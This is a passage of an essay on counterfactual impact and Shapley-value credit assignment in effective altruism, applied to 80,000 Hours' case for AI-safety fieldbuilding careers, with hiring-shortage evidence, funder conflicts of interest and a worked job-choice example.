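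Halstead's example about voting is less convincing. Suppose one candidate would bring $10 billion more in benefits than the other, 10 million people vote for that candidate, and each has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Each vote is worth $1,000 in expectation. Halstead worried that dividing the credit among the voters would reduce each one's impact to $1,000, and that multiplying by the odds would then reduce it to a hundredth of a cent, so no altruist would bother to vote. Commenters replied that this discounts twice, and that people should use either the share or the probability. With these numbers, both give $1,000.

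In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim defends the Shapley value with the example of Covid vaccines. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, so if each team calculates its counterfactual impact by treating the other two teams' work as given, the three impacts add up to 37.5% of a vaccine's value, even though the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim fears that funders who reason this way could turn down all three teams when at least one is well worth funding.

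A commenter answered with a case in which a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team or two would produce a net gain of 2 units, but three would produce only 1. Each team's Shapley value is still positive, at a third of a unit, so if teams go ahead whenever their share is positive, all three will try. If they have the same goals, they would do better to agree on who should try. Manheim replied that organisations often control only their own part of a project and can't choose how many others take part.

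Someone choosing a career therefore needs to know what difference their choice makes, after accounting for how other people would respond. A funder needs to know the same for each grant, and for combinations of grants when the organisations depend on each other. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, described 100 organisations campaigning for a policy when any 50 would have been enough. Splitting the credit equally would give each organisation 1%, but funding one more of them would have achieved nothing.

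Counterfactual impact works less well for assigning praise. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the counterfactual impact of each was arguably zero, but it would be odd to say that neither deserves any credit. Under the Shapley value, each gets half the credit. A funder might reasonably use a rule like this to reward past work, and so encourage more of it, while using counterfactual impact to choose the next grant.

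Even as a way of giving credit, the rule gives results that depend on who counts as a separate party. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million on vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which get another 500,000 vaccinated. If the government counts as one party, the charity's share is 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. If the same government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each. The charity is still far cheaper per person than the government, so in this case a funder would reach the same conclusion either way.

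An organisation could exploit an equal split of credit by counting its parts as separate parties. If 80,000 Hours and a recruit were both necessary, each gets half the credit. If 80,000 Hours lists its advisers and its job board separately, and both were necessary, its share rises to two-thirds.

*Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing up value, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting systems. Every method has drawbacks, so people have to choose which ones to accept.

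Getting the necessary information is an even bigger obstacle. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value is the right tool in principle for benefits that arrive in lumps. If it takes two farmers to lift a rock, the second to join adds the whole benefit, but both deserve equal credit. This calculation is easy because everyone knows the rock needs two people. It is much harder for a campaign against a harmful custom such as footbinding, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough people gave it up. Nobody knew in advance how many people would be enough.

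Credit for a person's career is hard to divide for the same reason. Splitting it among four influences, such as those listed in Coefficient Giving's survey, would require knowing what the person would have done under each of the 16 possible combinations of those influences.

### How organisations discount their own claims

In practice, organisations rarely claim full credit for a result. In the discussion under Savoie's post, a commenter from 80,000 Hours said that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would otherwise have made the same change six months to four years later. If 80,000 Hours brings a 40-year career forward by two years, it claims 5% of that career. It sometimes allowed for other groups' costs as well.

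The commenter thought this made it hard for claims to add up to more than 100%. That is plausible for two or three organisations, but four that each claimed 30% would reach 120%. In Savoie's example, each would then report $300 raised for $500 spent, which would no longer look like a success, even though the claims would still add up to $1,200. The discount would lead to the right decision for the wrong reason, because each organisation was necessary for the whole $1,000.

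An older evaluation fits the 30% figure. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) looked at 107 people who had significantly changed their plans, 39 of whom were earning to give. They expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years and attributed £700,000 of it, or about 28%, to 80,000 Hours. The estimate relied on the donors' forecasts and their guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

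80,000 Hours changed its measures in 2019. One new measure, the "criteria-based plan change", counts people who took a different job or course and had at least a 30% chance of not doing so without 80,000 Hours. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this standard. The 30% is a minimum, whereas in 2018 it was close to the most that 80,000 Hours would claim. The number of changes that would not otherwise have happened is therefore between about 80, if the chance was 30% for everyone, and 266, if it was 100%.

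Fundraising organisations have more detailed methods. In *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, written for Giving What We Can, Whitfield (2025) tells them to multiply the donations they influenced by the proportion that would not otherwise have happened. Giving What We Can's best guess at this proportion for 2020–2022 was 30% for people who had taken its pledge and 26% for other donors. Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation, used 32%. Both organisations' more cautious estimates were between 17% and 20%.

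CEARCH, a separate research group, put the figure for Giving What We Can's pledgers at 50%, much higher than Giving What We Can's own estimate, but the two evaluations also adjusted the donation records differently. Giving What We Can raised its recorded total by 27% to allow for missing donations, while CEARCH cut it by 22% because people tend to overstate what they give. After these adjustments, Giving What We Can credited itself with 38% of pledgers' recorded donations, and CEARCH credited it with 39%.

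Whitfield recommends asking donors in several ways what they would otherwise have given, and weighting each answer by the size of the donation. Suppose a fundraiser has ten donors. Nine give $1,000 each and would otherwise have given nothing, while the other gives $91,000 and would have given it anyway. The fundraiser influenced 90% of the donors but only 9% of the money. The toolkit also counts what staff could have donated from better-paid jobs. It suggests assuming that they would earn twice as much and give away half, which makes the cost of their time equal to their current salary.

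Giving What We Can estimated in its 2023–2024 evaluation that the average person who pledges 10% of their income will donate $100,000 by retirement. It counted only about $15,000 of this as high-impact giving that it caused. Only part of the other $85,000 is credit that other organisations could claim, because the evaluation also discounted donations that come late or go to less effective charities.

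None of these discounts shows how often two organisations count the same person. Whitfield suggests asking donors who else is to thank for their gift, which would help a little. A reader of Savoie's post proposed a shared, anonymous database of donations. A similar database of career changes would show how many of 80,000 Hours' 266 people BlueDot or MATS also counted, but not which of the organisations those people could have done without.

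## How the idea shapes AI-safety career advice

In 2026, 80,000 Hours used the multiplier argument to steer people who want to work on AI safety towards jobs that few of them apply for. In its review of fieldbuilding, it calls the work one of the most important ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and recommends it even to people well suited to research or policy. Its staff say they have seen many people leave promising careers in those areas and do more good as fieldbuilders, but they don't explain how they compared the two. Jake McKinnon, who joined 80,000 Hours after running an effective altruism group at Stanford, advises anyone who would "be good at almost anything" to go into fieldbuilding.

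80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* is for experienced managers. AI safety organisations are looking for chief operating officers, recruiters, programme managers to run events and fellowships, and chiefs of staff, who take over part of a chief executive's work. One chief of staff led a hiring round and drafted public statements so that the chief executive could concentrate on more urgent strategic questions. A recruiter can also help other organisations by referring good runners-up to them.

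The ideal candidate has helped an organisation grow from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100, and also knows the AI safety field well. Few people have both qualifications. Employers sometimes turn down experienced managers early in the hiring process, often because the applicants haven't shown that they understand the organisation's priorities. Someone who builds IT systems needs less of this knowledge than someone who may have to stand in for the chief executive.

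In January, after a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, 80,000 Hours published the newsletter post *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which lists research managers, executives, founders, communicators and support staff. Research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. The managers don't need to be great researchers, and 80,000 Hours thinks project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well.

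80,000 Hours expects demand for all these people to grow as more money arrives. It suggested in its fieldbuilding review that a stock market listing by Anthropic could bring a surge of donations to AI safety. Anthropic has since gone public. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

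### Bergal's claim about marginal hires

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal thinks many of the "marginal hires" at larger AI safety organisations, roughly the people who only just get the job, could found a capacity-building organisation or join one early, and would do more good there. Bergal's examples of these larger organisations include Apollo Research, the think tank RAND and Anthropic's safety teams. 80,000 Hours endorses the claim in a footnote.

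The claim depends on what happens to the job the person leaves. 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile *Working at effective altruist organisations* describes a chain of replacements. If you turn down a job at GiveWell, Alice takes it instead of one at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bob takes the job there, and the one he would have had at Founders Pledge stays empty. The movement loses the work of the last job in the chain, plus any difference in how well people do the other jobs.

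Many research fellows are looking for work, so when a junior researcher leaves a job, the chain of replacements may end with someone who would otherwise have left the field, in which case little is lost. But the junior researchers who are easiest to replace may also be the least able to start an organisation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that he didn't know how many marginal hires could start one, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

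Shlegeris also thought it was very unclear whether Redwood, which does research, or MATS, which trains researchers, had found the better way to increase the amount of good safety research. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed with Bergal that people undervalue capacity-building, but put more emphasis on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. That would produce more mentoring without anyone changing jobs.

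Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare direct work with capacity-building. In 2021, Bergal split the week between making grants for technical research and for capacity-building, and later dropped the technical half because capacity-building seemed several times more valuable. Bergal now thinks opportunities in technical grantmaking are significantly better than they were. Even if the original judgement was right, it compared two jobs in grantmaking, and a researcher deciding whether to start a training programme faces a different choice.

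### What the evidence of a shortage shows

Kairos and Constellation based their estimate of 2,000 research fellows and 300 others on roughly 20 research fellowships and seven for everyone else. The estimate counts trainees but not vacancies. If employers had 3,000 research jobs and 200 others to fill (invented figures), the field would still be short of researchers. The estimate also leaves out operations staff hired straight from other sectors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but need people who know AI safety to run programmes.

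The IAPS example compares all the applicants for a fellowship with only the qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. Suppose 3,000 people apply for 30 fellowships and 60 of them are good enough, while four good candidates apply for the job. That would be two good candidates for each fellowship and four for the job. IAPS did struggle to find operations staff, but this comparison doesn't show that good fellows were easier to find.

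John Teichman's interviews for MATS were mostly about technical work, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Employers also wanted people who could run experiments quickly on existing research agendas and, increasingly, people to manage projects across organisations. These findings support training research managers more clearly than starting another introductory course. A commenter asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up and was told that MATS hadn't formally checked.

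80,000 Hours also surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations (Barnes 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, but also people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI safety, and some of these shortages are in direct work.

None of this measures how much good people would do if they filled these jobs. A job may be hard to fill because few people can do it, or because the employer wants an unlikely combination of skills. Employers have also estimated how much their recent hires are worth in donations, but 80,000 Hours warned in the 2017 profile that employers had an incentive to exaggerate to attract applicants.

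Job seekers, however, often see a crowded market. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why jobs in a supposedly neglected field attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, repeated that many applicants don't fit the job, and added that organisations can't always manage more staff. Nick answered that organisations should then spend more on middle managers and training. Another commenter compared the recruitment drive to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

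If Barnes is right about management, a good manager may allow an organisation to hire several more people, while another junior applicant only adds to the competition for existing jobs. This is a good argument for the jobs in the scaling review, but a weaker one for fieldbuilding that mainly brings in beginners.

### If AI does the junior research

New recruits may also arrive too late. The commenter who thought that half of next year's entrants might never catch up with AI at research would already put less effort into people at the earliest stages. Suppose a year of fieldbuilding adds half a researcher on average, and each recruit then needs a year of training. If junior research stays useful for ten years from the start of the fieldbuilding, the field gains four years of research from that one year of fieldbuilding, but if it stays useful for only three, the field gains six months.

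OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much AI agents are speeding up its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

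The results also varied widely by task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement, though one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Agents are therefore already doing some of the work that might have taught a junior researcher the job, but they don't yet do the whole job.

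Better models could also help newcomers contribute sooner, as one of Bergal's commenters argued. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people tried to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR, which tests AI systems, randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment covered only one task and didn't test whether beginners gained as much as experts.

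The people MATS interviewed thought experts gained more from AI than junior engineers did. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed AI code, while junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. 80,000 Hours similarly argues for hiring people in mid-career because, as AI does more of the work, organisations will need experienced managers to check the results and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

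But the engineers in the MATS interviews were using technical judgement, which a good people manager may not have. The evidence is better for a senior researcher who can supervise AI systems than for a project manager who can't tell whether the systems' code is good. Agents may also take over part of the supervision, since they did well at checking training runs at OpenAI.

The objection counts against doing junior research as well as recruiting junior researchers, because someone who turns down a fieldbuilding job to become a junior researcher may also have only a few useful years. The objection matters much less for a chief of staff who helps colleagues get more done this month. The commenter who raised it agreed that it also applies much less to policy and communications.

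### What people give up

Some of the managers 80,000 Hours wants to attract already run useful organisations, such as health charities, that would have to replace them if they left. A commenter on Bergal's post said that Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that people who may be better suited to other work consider other options. The commenter also thought that many talented people stay out of AI safety only because they underrate themselves.

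Direct work can attract and train people too. An academic can do research for most of the week and still teach dozens of students. 80,000 Hours also gives the example of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill that set off a wide public debate and probably introduced many policymakers to the subject. But it argues that direct work reliably attracts and trains people only if those doing it make time for this, and that an academic who cares little about mentoring won't train many researchers. This leaves a good case for Greenblatt's suggestion, since a researcher who enjoys mentoring could supervise a few fellows and keep the research job.

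Fieldbuilding also tends to give people weaker career capital, especially outside AI safety. A published paper or a job in a senator's office impresses employers who have never heard of an AI policy fellowship. Fieldbuilders usually get less mentoring and develop less expertise in any one subject, and their median pay is lower than that of technical staff. 80,000 Hours says that people find it easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than to move back. This gives someone undecided a reason to start with research, unless the fieldbuilding job is unusually good or urgent.

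Fieldbuilders meet many people and can take on responsibility quickly. Many senior staff at AI safety organisations started in fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours also expects AI to make social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable. One of Bergal's commenters thought that able people exaggerate the risk of getting stuck, and proposed that Coefficient Giving insure them against it by paying a monthly stipend for up to five years to anyone whose project failed and who couldn't find another decent job.

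### The interests behind the advice

When 80,000 Hours recommends fieldbuilding, it is recommending its own kind of work. In 2017, it told readers to take its views on jobs at effective altruist organisations "with a grain of salt" for a similar reason. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, and Bergal lists 80,000 Hours among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team. That team also ran the career survey that 80,000 Hours cites as evidence that fieldbuilding works, and Bergal commented on drafts of the fieldbuilding review.

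MATS also receives money from Coefficient Giving, and Kidd advised on the MATS interviews and supplied the ideas for the January post. Agreement between these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Other sources are also hard to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and on Coefficient Giving's staff for information about grantmaking. It found only anecdotes for the common belief that the field lacks founders.

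These connections don't show that the advice is wrong. Coefficient Giving also funds technical research and policy work, and could move money there if it thought fieldbuilding was a waste. People often join or fund fieldbuilding organisations because they already believe in the work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt could lose staff if people follow Bergal's advice, so their partial agreement is some evidence for it, although Bergal chose whom to quote.

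The larger problem is that these organisations may hear more about their successes than their mistakes. People whose careers 80,000 Hours improved may write to thank it, but a fieldbuilder who would have done better research than any of their recruits may never find out. An outside evaluator could follow people who had offers for both research and fieldbuilding jobs and compare what each group went on to do, though the groups might differ in other ways.

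### Choosing between two jobs

Suppose a software engineer has two offers, one for a junior research job and one to help run a fellowship. To use invented numbers, say the engineer would do 10 units of good a year in the research job. The runner-up for that job would do 8 units there, or 3 in another job. If the engineer takes the research job, the two of them do 13 units in total. If the engineer turns it down, the runner-up takes it and does 8, so the engineer's research adds 5.

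The fellowship can train 30 people a year with the engineer's help and 20 without it, and nobody else suitable has applied for the job. One in ten of the extra fellows would not otherwise have entered the field, so the engineer's year brings in one recruit. Half of such recruits take jobs that equally good people would have filled, so the year adds half a researcher on average. If a recruit does 5 units a year more than before, for four years, the fellowship job adds 10 units.

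The fellowship job wins by 10 units to 5, but the table shows how changing one fact at a time can alter the result.

| What the engineer finds out | Research job adds | Fellowship job adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5 | 10 |
| Nobody else could do the research job | 10 | 10 |
| The engineer would do 20 units of research a year | 15 | 10 |
| Without the engineer, the fellowship would still train 28 people | 5 | 2 |
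| Only one in 50 extra fellows would not otherwise have entered the field | 5 | 2 |
| Recruits stay useful for one year | 5 | 2.5 |

The engineer would have more reason to choose the fellowship job if it also helped people who would have entered the field anyway start sooner. The research job would look better if the engineer could also supervise a fellow one day a week, or would find it hard to return to research later.

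The engineer can ask the research employer how close the runner-up was, and ask the fellowship what it will do if the job stays empty. Finding out what the fellowship's rejected applicants did next would help show how many fellows need the programme. The engineer could also ask to teach a BlueDot course part-time before deciding, to get some idea of whether they are good at fieldbuilding.
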